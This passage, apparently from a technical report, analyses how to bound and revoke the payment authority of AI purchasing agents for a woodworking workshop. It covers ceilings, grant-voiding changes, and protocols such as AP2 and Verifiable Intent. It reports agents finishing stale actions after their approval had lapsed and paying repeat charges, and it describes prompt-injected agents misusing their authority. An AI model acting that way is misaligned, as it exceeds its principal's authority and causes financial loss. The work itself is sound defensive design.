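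Suppose an outside tester must attest that the agent can check suppliers before its limit can rise above $100. By Proposition 5, if no such attestation exists and the agent has no way to bring one about, it cannot reach the higher amounts. The bound can then stay at $100, but only if every route to a higher limit requires the attestation. If the software also grants a temporary $1,000 limit after ten urgent orders, the bound is at least $1,000.

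Whether evidence counts as outside evidence depends on whether the agent could produce or buy it, and a tester's nominal independence proves little. An agent with $100 to spend could buy a certificate from a careless tester who charges $80. A countersignature from a bookkeeper who signs whatever the agent forwards has the same problem. Zhang and Zhang suggest independent audits, human countersignatures and evaluations that the agent cannot run on itself, but they leave open how independent these are in practice.

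Once a tester signs an attestation, the limit rises to the level it unlocks, even if the test was poor. The size of the test and the choice of cases therefore matter as much as the signature.

The owner can also combine the two kinds of evidence. If a clean record can raise the limit to $500 and anything higher needs the attestation, the bound is $500 until the tester signs. This is probably the most practical arrangement for the workshop, since the agent can buy a few boxes of screws without anyone paying for a test first.

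The ceiling has to stay fixed for the reason given in Proposition 6. With a fixed ceiling, the bound holds under any evidence rule, even one that an attacker wrote. If performance can raise the ceiling, and the agent can produce the evidence for each stage, the only guaranteed limit is the one at the highest stage. For example, an agent limited to $100 today has no guaranteed limit if the highest stage is "no limit".

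### Published ladders under the same rule

Sharif's August draft formally meets the rule that performance must not raise the ceiling, because its top level stops at $50,000 a payment. But the draft sets that figure, not the owner, and a cabinetmaker might want a limit of $2,000. Promotion needs no human decision, so an owner who sets no lower limit elsewhere should assume that any agent in the scheme could come to make $50,000 payments. The waiting periods only delay this, because they end whether or not anyone checks anything. Under the June draft, the limit stays at $1,000 a payment until the principal confirms the last promotion.

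Weber and Taneja require a recorded human authorisation for each step, so an agent can't promote itself. The authorisation formally counts as evidence from outside the agent, but it adds little to the agent's own record if the person only glances at the correction rate before giving it. Their highest tier also has no limit on amount, so the owner would have to add a ceiling.

The Cloud Security Alliance requires people to sign off on every promotion too. At the top level of its ladder, an agent may negotiate its boundaries "within policy" and request a temporary increase in its privileges. The Alliance's description could mean that a person fixes the policy and decides on each request, which would satisfy the rule, or that software grants requests because the agent has a good record, which would not.

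Two works on coding agents come closer. *Soei* (2026) ties authority to tested skill by granting an agent a level for one class of task when it does well enough on a set of reference tests. Even at the highest level, where the agent merges and deploys software unattended, it stays within a policy that a human sets. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is stricter about certain actions, requiring human authorisation for them however clean the agent's record. The workshop does the same for changes to a supplier's bank details.

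A strict spending limit is not always a ceiling in this sense. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a ledger stops the agent from spending more than its balance of tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. The ledger also holds a bonus for verified good outcomes, so unless somebody caps the bonus, good performance increases what the agent can spend.

### Changes that can end a grant

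A ceiling limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't show whether the agent is still the one the owner approved. Suppose the agent's supplier replaces Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 overnight. The login, the tools and the $5,000 ceiling stay the same. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, Sonnet paid the repeat charges that Opus refused, and the workshop's ceiling would allow such payments.

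For this reason, the grant also lists the kinds of change it can survive. If any other kind of change occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next payment, even if the agent's limits are exactly as before. Zhang and Zhang describe six classes of change that call for another look. Applied to the workshop, they might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Why the old grant may not fit | Usual response |
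|---|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, skills or memory | The supplier installs a new model | Something different now chooses the payments | Test again; continue only if the grant covers this kind of change |
| Tools or access | The agent, which could pay only by card, gains bank transfers | It can do things the owner did not consider | Recalculate its authority; reduce it or ask for a new grant |
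| Sub-agents | The agent hires another to book freight | The owner has never assessed the new agent | Give the new agent only what its part of the job needs |
| Phase of the task | The agent moves from comparing prices to ordering | The next action spends money and is harder to undo | Switch on payment authority for that phase alone |
| Sources the agent relies on | A line from a supplier's email becomes a standing rule in its memory | An outsider may be steering it | Record where the rule came from; review before large payments |
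| Enforcement | Someone turns off the bank's confirmation step | The safeguard behind the grant is gone | Stop payments until someone other than the agent approves the change |

The classes overlap. For example, a rule copied from an email changes both the agent's memory and the sources it relies on. Not every change voids a grant. The owner might let it survive minor updates from the same model maker but not a switch to another maker. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that trade and pay, since a tool update can change what they do while their mandate stays the same.

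The ceiling and the list of permitted changes work independently. If a permitted change leads to a proposal for $8,000, the monitor cuts it to $5,000 without involving a person. A change outside the list stops the grant until a person deals with it, even if every amount stays the same.

### Why the phase matters when the agent is identical

Suppose the agent spends the morning comparing hinges on forty suppliers' websites, then places an order at noon. Its model, memory and tools, including the payment tool, stay the same throughout. But completing the order requires it to move money, which comparing prices did not. The same kind of change happens when Zhang and Zhang's coding agent moves from testing to publishing. A monitor that checks only whether the agent or its tools have changed would miss both.

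If the agent had payment authority all morning, an instruction planted on any of the forty websites could have led it to misuse that authority before it needed to pay for anything. The owner can avoid this risk by granting the authority only when the order is ready. Someone or something other than the agent has to decide when that is, because otherwise the agent could be fooled by a planted instruction into thinking the payment phase had begun.

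The authority should also end with the phase. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. In its main example, an agent has to carry a time-out setting from one file into another. PORTICO grants access to the second file when the work reaches that point and withdraws it when that part is done. A request for unrelated packaging notes fails because the task never needs them. The workshop could likewise let the agent pay the hinge supplier from when the owner accepts the order until the payment clears.

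Relying on the agent to notice that its authority has ended would be risky. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Gemma model on 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, one of these lapsed. The runs were in pairs that were identical up to that point, after which only one run in each pair included a notice of the lapse. Gemma went ahead in all 32 runs without a notice and in eight of the 32 with one. Qwen went ahead in 14 of 22 without a notice and in three of 22 with one.

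Giving the agents a status tool to consult made almost no difference. Across all the runs, Qwen went ahead with stale actions 26 times with the tool and 26 without it, and Gemma 32 times with it and 34 without. A notice clearly helps, but if an agent still completes a quarter of the stale actions, the system that carries them out needs to check them.

### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

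Zhang and Zhang's monitor checks whether a grant survives a change. The method in Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead recalculates the agent's authority whenever a relevant change occurs. Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the fixed ceiling and with increases that depend on evidence, and adds a procedure for deciding which evidence still counts and what authority follows from it.

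A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it meets two conditions:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t),

where X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose a tester certifies in March that the agent matches typed invoices reliably. In June, the board supplier starts sending photographs of handwritten invoices. The certificate is genuine and has not expired, so it is still valid, but it does not apply to the handwritten invoices. In the same way, a test of last year's model remains a true record of last year's model.

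Evidence that meets both conditions supports claims such as "this agent matches invoices reliably". The principal's policy turns those claims into limits, which can never exceed the ceiling. If the evidence consists of skill tests, Shajari's method ties authority to verified competence. But it also accepts other evidence, such as security checks or reports on market conditions, so using it does not guarantee that anyone has tested the agent's skills.

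A version number, which Shajari calls the authority epoch, goes up by one every time the limits change. Each approval carries the number in force when the agent received it. In Shajari's example, a trade is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. Before it is sent, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. Software that watches only for policy changes might still send the trade, because nobody has edited a policy. A gateway that compares the two numbers rejects it, and the trade needs a complete new approval under version 42.

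Checking the version number does not catch every outdated approval. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order has received the compliance clearance it needs. If the compliance department withdraws the clearance, that order should stop, but the agent's general limit and the version number stay the same. Shajari proposes a second counter for such cases, but the prototype does not include it.

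### The trading tests

Shajari built the prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading program, and connected it to a simulated broker. The tests cover six situations:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to trade a permitted share, an option and an unlisted type of derivative | Only the share order reaches the broker |
| An untested model replaces the tested one | The agent's authority shrinks |
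| The market moves into conditions the evidence doesn't cover, then returns | The limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops; both recover afterwards |
| Two policies face the same loss of evidence | One allows $1,000 and no live trading; the other allows $5,000 and live trading |
| Someone changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changes |
| An order approved before a reduction arrives after it | The gateway rejects it before it reaches the broker |

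In the test with the changing market, the ceiling was $30,000 throughout, and even in good conditions the policy allowed only a third of that. The agent did not change, but after the reduction it could only propose simulated trades of up to $1,000, and a human had to approve each one.

The comparison of the two policies is probably the most instructive one for the workshop. The evidence, market and ceiling were the same, yet one limit was five times the other. An attestation alone therefore doesn't determine the dollar limit, because the owner still has to decide how much expected loss to accept.

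The tests show that the prototype follows its own rules, but not that those rules would protect a trader. Shajari designed the method, the prototype and the test situations, and has patent applications pending in this area. The tests fed each change directly to the prototype, so they do not measure how long it would take to notice a real market disruption. They also used prepared evidence and did not measure how well any agent trades. The prototype reduced and restored authority, but never promoted an agent from a low starting level.

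The result for the rejected old order is even more limited. The test sent the order straight to the gateway, so it did not cover the queue in Shajari's example. The prototype also controlled the simulated broker. A real broker that doesn't use version numbers could accept an order even if the agent's authority had shrunk just after the gateway's check. Preventing that requires the broker to take part in the check, which Shajari did not test.

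### What a fixed ceiling costs

Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling. The theorem still holds when the ceiling is too high, but it then protects very little. A ceiling that is too low interrupts useful work. The workshop regularly receives $4,000 deliveries of board, so a $2,000 ceiling would send every one to the owner. A $5,000 ceiling lets them through, but it also lets a thief who controls the agent take $5,000 at a time.

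An owner can base the ceilings on the loss the business could survive before anyone noticed. If the owner reads the bank statement every Friday and the workshop could absorb a loss of $10,000, the weekly ceiling is $10,000. The owner can then set a lower ceiling of $5,000 on single payments. A rare larger purchase, such as an $18,000 saw, can have its own grant that covers one payment to one seller.

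The burden of needless suspensions is harder to estimate. The strictest rule would void the grant after any change to the agent's stored state. An agent that makes a note after every invoice would then need about fifty new grants a month, which is no better than approving every payment by hand. Voiding the grant only when the list of tools changes would cause far fewer interruptions, but the grant would remain valid after changes of model, memory and phase. Zhang and Zhang want a rule between these two, suited to the task, but they have not tested any particular list of permitted changes.

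Even a sensible list can fail when changes combine. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that may add a software component and may edit a configuration file. Each change is harmless alone, but together they can open a connection to the outside. They regard this as the main open problem in their model. A company that hosts a model may also alter it without telling anyone, and if the monitor cannot detect the change, it cannot suspend the grant in response.

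Shajari's version numbers can also interrupt orders. The prototype keeps one number for all of an agent's limits, so changing any limit, even raising it, invalidates approved orders that are still waiting. Lowering the limit for board, for example, would invalidate a waiting order for glue. An attacker could exploit this by feeding the system false signs of trouble, so that it keeps cutting the agent's authority and rejecting its orders. The workshop might then run out of hinges even though no money was stolen. Shajari suggests asking for a second source when the evidence is ambiguous and acting at once when it is strong, but has not tested this against an attacker.

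Nobody knows how often any of this would happen. Zhang and Zhang's paper is purely formal and includes no field data. For a first study, they propose repeating the same tasks while making controlled changes to the agent. Researchers would record how often old grants stay in force, how often the agent then does something outside its original authority, how often a harmless change suspends a grant, and how often users have to approve the agent again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through use, also argues that tests should separately measure whether a grant survives and whether its effects stay contained. Otherwise, a system could earn a perfect score for keeping payments under $5,000 even if an untested model made all of them.

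## How payment protocols record an agent's limits

The hinge supplier and the card company can't see a spending limit that exists only in the workshop's own software. If the agent got past that software and ordered $900 of hinges against a $200 limit, the supplier would see a valid card and ship the goods. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that sellers, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised an agent to do. Several new protocols record that authorisation in mandates that sellers and payment companies can check.

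Google's AP2 is worth following closely because its documentation sets out every field and check. AP2 limits how much an agent may spend, with whom and on what, but it doesn't test whether the agent is good at buying.

### Who signs and who checks

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The Shopping Agent finds the goods, assembles the order and makes the purchase.
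- The Trusted Surface is a screen, for example in a banking app, that shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent before signing it.
- The Merchant supplies the goods and signs the terms of the order.
- The Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the payment details and releases them for approved purchases.
- The Merchant Payment Processor handles the payment for the seller.

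One company may play several of these roles. Only the Trusted Surface has to be free of language models, but every role must run its checks in ordinary code that gives the same answer each time. AP2's design assumes that prompt injection can't be prevented, so it treats every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker.

A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the Credential Provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each can be open, stating limits but no particular purchase, or closed, naming one purchase. A user who is present approves the finished order and signs the closed mandates. A user who will be away signs open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones later.

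### Buying shoes while the user is away

AP2's documentation includes sample data for a pair of limited-edition gold shoes. The purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks for the shoes. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for one pair from one shop, and an open Payment Mandate for up to $200 to the same shop. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them, and both expire after an hour.
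2. The Trusted Surface shows the drafts to the user, confirms the user's identity, for instance by fingerprint, and signs them. The Payment Mandate includes a hash of the Checkout Mandate, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. This ties the money to the shoes. The user then leaves.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final order: one pair for $199, with 30-day returns.
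4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the order that the shop signed.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the Credential Provider. It checks the signatures, confirms that $199 to this shop is within the limits, and issues a payment token for the purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop, which checks that the order is the one it signed and contains only permitted items.
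7. The processor checks the Payment Mandates that came with the token and takes the payment.
8. The processor signs a Payment Receipt for the agent, the Credential Provider and the network, and the shop signs a Checkout Receipt for the agent. Each receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate it answers, and an error code if the purchase failed.

The shop signs its price in step 3, before it receives any mandate, so it can't read the $200 cap first and charge exactly that. If it changes the price afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails.

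All this protects the user only if the agent has no other way to pay. AP2 helps by releasing payment details only after the Credential Provider has verified the Payment Mandate. The *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds AP2 to the checkout format of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), also forbids either side from returning to an unprotected checkout once both have agreed to use mandates. But if the workshop's card number is saved in the agent's browser, the agent can still use it at any site that accepts ordinary card payments.

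The agent might also sign two orders under the same mandate before either receipt arrives. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting a mandate again until a receipt shows that the previous attempt failed, but it relies on the agent's own software to follow that rule. Credential Providers, networks and processors may reject the extra order, though AP2 doesn't require them to. The documentation suggests having ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. The workshop has good reason to insist on this check, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine repeat charges in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

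### Matching the cart to the list

The shop's check on items is stricter than a spending limit. The open Checkout Mandate contains a list of requirements, each with a quantity and one or more acceptable products. Let q_i be the quantity in requirement i and c_j the number of units of product j in the cart. The cart passes only if the products can be assigned to the requirements so that

Σ_j f_ij = q_i for every requirement i, and

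Σ_i f_ij = c_j for every product j,

where f_ij is the number of units of product j that count towards requirement i. It must be zero if requirement i doesn't accept product j. The first equation rules out missing items and the second rules out extra ones.

Suppose the workshop needs a hinge of type A or B for one job and a hinge of type A for a second. A cart with one A and one B should pass. Simple software might assign the A to the first job, leave only the B for the second, and wrongly reject the cart. AP2's documentation suggests treating the check as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation that finds a valid assignment whenever one exists.

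Qwen3-35B added unrequested products to its carts in the tests by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, and those carts would fail this check. But the agent drafts the list. If it misunderstands "more of the soft-close hinges" and lists the wrong part number, and the owner signs without noticing, the order will pass every later check. The owner's glance at the approval screen is the only safeguard against that mistake, so choosing the item is still a skill to test.

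### Writing a tier as a mandate

The workshop's tier 2 allows payments of up to $200 each and $2,500 a month to listed suppliers. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines constraints for most of these limits. An amount range sets the limit on each payment, a list of allowed payees names the suppliers, and a recurrence rule lets the agent use the mandate more than once. A budget limits the total. Other constraints include which card the agent may use and when the payment may take place.

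The monthly limit is hard to record because the budget has no time period. It covers everything the agent spends under that mandate, so the owner would have to sign a new mandate each month. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task needs, which suits buying a pair of shoes better than a month of routine orders. The Checkout Mandate is also designed for one purchase, since its item check can't spread one list over several orders. For routine supplies, the owner would either sign a new item list for each order or omit the list and rely on the payees and amounts.

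Somebody also has to keep the running total. A payment of x dollars fits a budget B only if

x + (everything already spent under the mandate) ≤ B,

and the mandate itself doesn't record what the agent has spent. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV card specifications, has published a draft framework that addresses this. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, it would cover cumulative spending limits and recurring purchases. A shared service could keep track of each mandate's status, so that everyone involved in a payment could consult the same record.

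The documentation for version 0.2 is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, and the shoe example correctly writes $200 as 20000. Another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents. The budget field takes any number, and its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. Two companies that read these fields differently could disagree about a limit by a factor of 100, so the workshop should test each limit with a payment just above it before relying on it.

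Some of the owner's rules don't fit AP2. It identifies a payee by an ID, a name and, optionally, a website, none of which would show that a familiar supplier's invoice has a new bank account number. AP2 started with card payments, and support for bank transfers is still planned, so the invoices the workshop pays by transfer would stay under the bank's controls. No standard constraint covers contract terms either, so the owner would need a separate check to catch subscriptions that renew automatically.

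Step-up approval needs no special field. An agent can't use a $200 mandate for a $240 order, so it takes the finished order to the owner, who can sign the closed mandates directly. The merchant can also call the owner back if it can't tell whether an order meets the limits. In Tier 1, the owner signs every purchase directly in this way.

### The mandates AP2 used before

Older descriptions of AP2 use different names. The version Google launched in September 2025 had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, when the user was absent, the Intent Mandate set the rules for the purchase and the agent later generated a Cart Mandate. Glama's *AP2 Mandates*, which documents software built on the three-mandate format, shows an Intent Mandate with a maximum amount and optional lists of merchants and product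 categories.

Version 0.2 moved these limits into the open Checkout and Payment Mandates. The closed Checkout Mandate has the same function as the old Cart Mandate. Because the limits on goods are separate from the limits on money, the seller and the payment companies each receive the limits they have to check.

Google released version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 28 April 2026 and announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a FIDO working group will develop AP2 further, along with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

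### Mastercard's three layers

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, records the same kind of permission as a chain of signatures. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the overview of draft 0.1, describes three layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider of the payment credential | The user's identity, part of the card number and the key of the user's device | About a year |
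| 2 | The user's device | The limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The payment, for the network, and the order, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

If the user confirms the exact purchase, the second layer contains the final order and expires after about 15 minutes. The agent signs nothing. In either case, a checker can trace the purchase back through the signatures to the user and the card.

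A draft submitted to the IETF lists the limits that Verifiable Intent can express, including merchants, items, payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. The list is close to AP2's. Mastercard separates constraints that software enforces, such as amount, payee and merchant, from descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. In Mastercard's example, a user requests a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Software can enforce the price limit and the shop, but if the user also wanted a blue racket, getting the colour right would depend on the agent.

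Mastercard also runs Agent Pay, a service through which agents pay by card. Legal Context Protocol describes it as registering each agent and issuing it payment tokens that stand in for the card number. Registration establishes an agent's identity and authorisation but does not test how well it shops. When Mastercard published Verifiable Intent in March 2026, tools for using it with Agent Pay were still to come, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*.

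### Checkout tokens, small payments and wallet caps

Other protocols are narrower, and one purchase may involve several of them. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, has agents sign their web requests so a shop can tell a recognised agent from an anonymous bot. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, standardises the checkout between an agent and a shop. At launch, its payment token specified a maximum amount, a seller and an expiry time, which is enough to limit one purchase.

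The Machine Payments Protocol and x402 serve software that pays for online services. In the basic form of x402, the seller answers a request with a price and the agent returns a signed payment for that amount. The signature covers only that payment, so a weekly limit has to be set elsewhere. It could be set in the wallet that holds the money, or in an AP2 mandate, since AP2's samples include a purchase that settles through x402 while the user is away.

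Dakota, a company that offers such wallets, checks its limits when each payment goes out. It counts everything that leaves the wallet, including fees, so at the workshop a $195 order with a $10 fee would exceed a $200 limit. Dakota also distinguishes a budget shared by all payees from a limit for each payee, and warns that confusing them is the most common way to authorise more than intended. With three suppliers, setting $2,500 as the limit for each instead of as the shared budget allows $7,500 in total.

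In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win and warns merchants against waiting for one. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports on efforts to make the protocols work together. A principal needs these links to preserve the agent's limits. If a mandate allows the agent to pay $200 to five suppliers and the next system records only the $200, the agent could pay it to anyone.

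AP2 and Verifiable Intent describe standing limits in the most similar terms:

| | AP2, version 0.2 | Verifiable Intent, draft 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Range for each payment; total budget | Range for each payment; total budget |
| Payee | List of allowed payees | List of allowed payees |
| Expiry | Optional; the documentation recommends the shortest workable time | 24 hours to 30 days when the agent acts alone |
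| Human approval | The user signs the limits beforehand or the finished purchase | The user signs the limits beforehand or the finished purchase |
| Revocation | No field in the mandates; the credential format allows an optional status check | Not described in Mastercard's overview |
| Evidence of competence | No field, but anyone may define new constraints | Not described in Mastercard's overview |

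### Raising, lowering and cancelling a limit

A promotion can let an agent spend more than the owner intended. Suppose the workshop's agent has spent $2,000 of its $2,500 budget when it passes the tests for tier 3, and the owner signs a new mandate for $25,000. Because AP2 counts spending separately for each mandate, the $2,000 doesn't count against the new one, and the old one still has $500 left. The agent could spend a total of $27,500 that month, although tier 3 allows $25,000. To keep to the limit, the owner would have to sign for only $22,500, or for $23,000 after making sure the old mandate has stopped working.

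Dakota used to have the same problem. Its customers could change a limit only by cancelling the mandate and creating another, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Now a customer can add a new version to an existing mandate with one signature, and earlier spending still counts toward the limit. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit, raising the limit to $20,000 leaves it with $11,000. Dakota also keeps the old versions, so the owner can see which limit applied to a payment.

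Demotion is harder, because signing a lower mandate doesn't cancel the higher one. Under AP2, the agent chooses which mandate to present, so an agent that follows planted instructions could use the old one. AP2's documentation recommends that the Shopping Agent let users manage their active mandates. This control helps when the agent's software works properly, but it won't stop an attacker who controls the agent.

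A checker outside the agent therefore has to know that the mandate is no longer valid. AP2 defines no revocation field, but its mandates use a credential format that can support one. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2025), a draft of that format, optionally lets a checker fetch revocation information from the issuer or another party. EMVCo's shared service could also show whether a permission is still active. Unless the companies that check the mandate use a method like these, the owner has to rely on its expiry date or a block on the card.

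A shorter mandate reduces the time a demoted agent can keep using its old limit, but the owner has to sign more often. If the owner signs a 30-day mandate on the first of the month and demotes the agent on the third, the old limit could remain usable for four more weeks. A weekly mandate with a budget of $5,800, roughly a week's share of tier 3, would limit the loss to that amount. The owner would have to sign 52 times a year, which seems worthwhile if it makes a demotion take effect within a week.

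### What the signatures prove

When every check passes, the signatures show that the holder of a trusted key approved certain limits, that the agent named in the mandate chose a particular purchase, and that the seller offered it on stated terms. The checks also confirm that the purchase was within the limits. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, lists better dispute resolution among the benefits of such evidence, though its weight in a dispute depends on the dispute rules.

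AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign a record of an agent's limits. In one, the user signs with a key tied to a digital credential from an issuer such as a bank. In the other, the company that provides the agent gets the user's consent and signs with its own key. The second way is simpler for the user, but the seller has to rely on the provider to have shown the user the right consent screen and kept its signing key away from the agent.

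Neither kind of signature shows that the agent is good at its task. The workshop could sign identical mandates for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and both mandates would pass every check, even though the two models had opposite results on repeat charges. Pico (2026) similarly argues in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* that Verifiable Intent proves that the cardholder authorised an agent but not that the agent can be trusted. Pico is promoting a product to fill this gap, but the distinction holds whether or not the product works.

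AP2's documentation accepts this limitation. It says that if an agent picks malicious products or makes poor decisions, the constraints keep the worst loss within bounds. The bounds are valuable, but an agent can stay well inside them while paying $190 for $175 worth of hinges or making a bad purchase that a seller steered it towards.

The mandate also identifies the agent by a key, not by its model, so it remains valid if the supplier replaces the model but keeps the key. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a proposal published as an IETF Internet-Draft, comes closer to detecting such a change. It requires each grant to include a digest (hash) of the approved program, an expiry time, and limits on single payments and on the total over a period. Only the issuer may widen the grant.

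Like the code attestation in Sharif's scheme, the digest identifies the program that is running but does not measure how well it buys. The change that matters most could also go undetected. Many agents call a model on another company's servers, and replacing that model might leave the workshop's program and its digest unchanged.

### Attaching a test result

AP2 lets anyone define a new constraint by giving it a unique name, a set of fields and a rule for evaluating it, so someone could define one for a test attestation. The following design is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the protocols.

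The owner's mandate would list the skills that a type of payment needs and the testers whose signatures count. Each tester would sign an attestation naming the skill, the version of the agent, the number of cases and failures, the limit that the result supports, and an expiry date. The Credential Provider would then allow a payment of x dollars only if

x ≤ min(C, A₁, …, A_k),

where C is the owner's ceiling for a single payment and A_i is the limit that the test of the i-th skill supports. An expired attestation, or one for another version of the agent, would count as zero.

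Suppose the owner signs a ceiling of $2,000. The agent's tests support $2,000 for every skill except matching invoices, where 598 clean cases support only $200, so the agent may pay up to $200 at a time. If it later completes 5,990 clean cases, the tester signs a new attestation and the limit rises to $2,000 without another signature from the owner. No test result can raise it further. This fits Zhang and Zhang's rules on fixed ceilings and outside evidence, as long as the testers on the owner's list are careful.

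The Credential Provider could check the tester's arithmetic instead of trusting it. Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, proposes signed receipts that contain an input, a decision to act or halt, and the version of the rule that connects them. The party relying on the receipt repeats the calculation. For the workshop, the input would be 598 clean cases, a tolerated loss of $1 per payment and the amount of the order. The formula from the section on test results would give "act" for a $180 order and "halt" for a $240 order.

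Adoption would be slow, because AP2 requires a checker to reject any constraint it doesn't recognise. This is safe, but a seller with older software would reject every order that included the new constraint. Putting the constraint in the Payment Mandate would keep it out of the seller's checks, although the Credential Provider, the payment processor and any network that checks the mandate would still have to support it.

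Another reason to keep test results from sellers is that a dishonest seller who learns that an agent did badly on repeat charges would know to try them. Even an honest seller has little reason to care whether the buyer's agent overpays. Such results might fit in the "signals" field of UCP's checkout format, which lets the company running the agent send the seller independently verifiable attestations to support authorisation and prevent abuse. But the field would better suit evidence that protects the seller, such as a test of whether an agent keeps its promises.

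For now, the workshop can use test results without changing any protocol. The owner keeps the attestations, works out the limit and signs an ordinary mandate for $200. Suppliers and card companies see the limit but not the evidence behind it. Each promotion needs a new mandate, but for a business with one agent and a few suppliers, signing one occasionally is much easier than persuading every payment company to support a new field. A large firm that wants its bank to verify the evidence would need something more like the design above.

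## Passing limited authority to other agents

When the workshop's purchasing agent orders two pallets of board, it might hire a second agent to book the freight, and that agent might hire a third to insure the load. Each agent needs enough authority to pay for what it buys. Attenuation keeps the helpers' authority within what the owner granted, but it doesn't ensure that the freight agent is good at booking freight.

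### How a shared card breaks the chain

In a company, authority to spend starts with the owners or the board, who let a manager spend up to a limit. The manager gives an agent part of that limit, and the agent may give a smaller part to a sub-agent. A bank or seller that relies on a payment needs to trace the authority for it back through these steps to someone who was entitled to make the first grant.

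If the owner instead gives the purchasing agent the company card, and that agent enters the number in the freight agent's booking form, the card company can't tell the owner's payments from either agent's. It can't limit the freight agent to $150, and cancelling the card stops the owner's payments too. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly share their own logins with agents, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. API keys, which programs use much like passwords, have a similar problem because anyone who obtains one can use it.

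Sharing a card also makes the payment record less reliable for deciding which agents to promote or demote. Suppose the workshop's agents make 600 payments in a year and 12 go wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the freight agent made 60 of the payments and all 12 mistakes, its own error rate is 20% and the purchasing agent's is zero. The shared card's statement doesn't show this, so the owner might demote the wrong agent.

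### Tokens that carry less at each step

OAuth is the standard that lets someone use a token to give an app limited access to an online account without sharing a password. An extension called token exchange covers cases where one program acts through another. A program submits a token representing the owner's permission and, where needed, a second token identifying the agent that will act. An authorisation server then issues a new token. As Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Authority*, token exchange can express either delegation or impersonation. With delegation, the new token identifies both the owner and the agent. With impersonation, it identifies only the owner, so a bank couldn't tell from the token that an agent was acting, just as it can't tell who is using a shared card.

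Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token gives less access than the original, because the server decides how much access to grant. Other standards help to narrow that access. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for a specific payment, such as $150 to one carrier, instead of general access to payments. According to NIST, Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of a permission along a chain of people and agents so that the permission narrows as they pass it on.

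With a type of token called a macaroon, the agent can add restrictions without going back to the server. Each restriction changes the token's signature:

s_new = HMAC(s_old, restriction),

where HMAC is a keyed hash, a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. The purchasing agent adds "freight only" and passes on the token with s_new. The freight agent can add further restrictions, but it can't recover s_old and so can't remove that one. The issuer, which knows the original key, repeats the calculation to check the token.

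Verifiable credentials, by contrast, are signed statements about a person, company or agent, and anyone who has the issuer's public key can check the signature. The issuer can also publish a list of credentials it has withdrawn. A tester could issue one to attest that the freight agent compares carriers' prices correctly.

NIST is still working out how to combine such standards for agents. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle delegation when it acts on someone's behalf. They did not ask how to measure an agent's skill. They also limited the first project to agents inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a freight agent that the workshop finds online.

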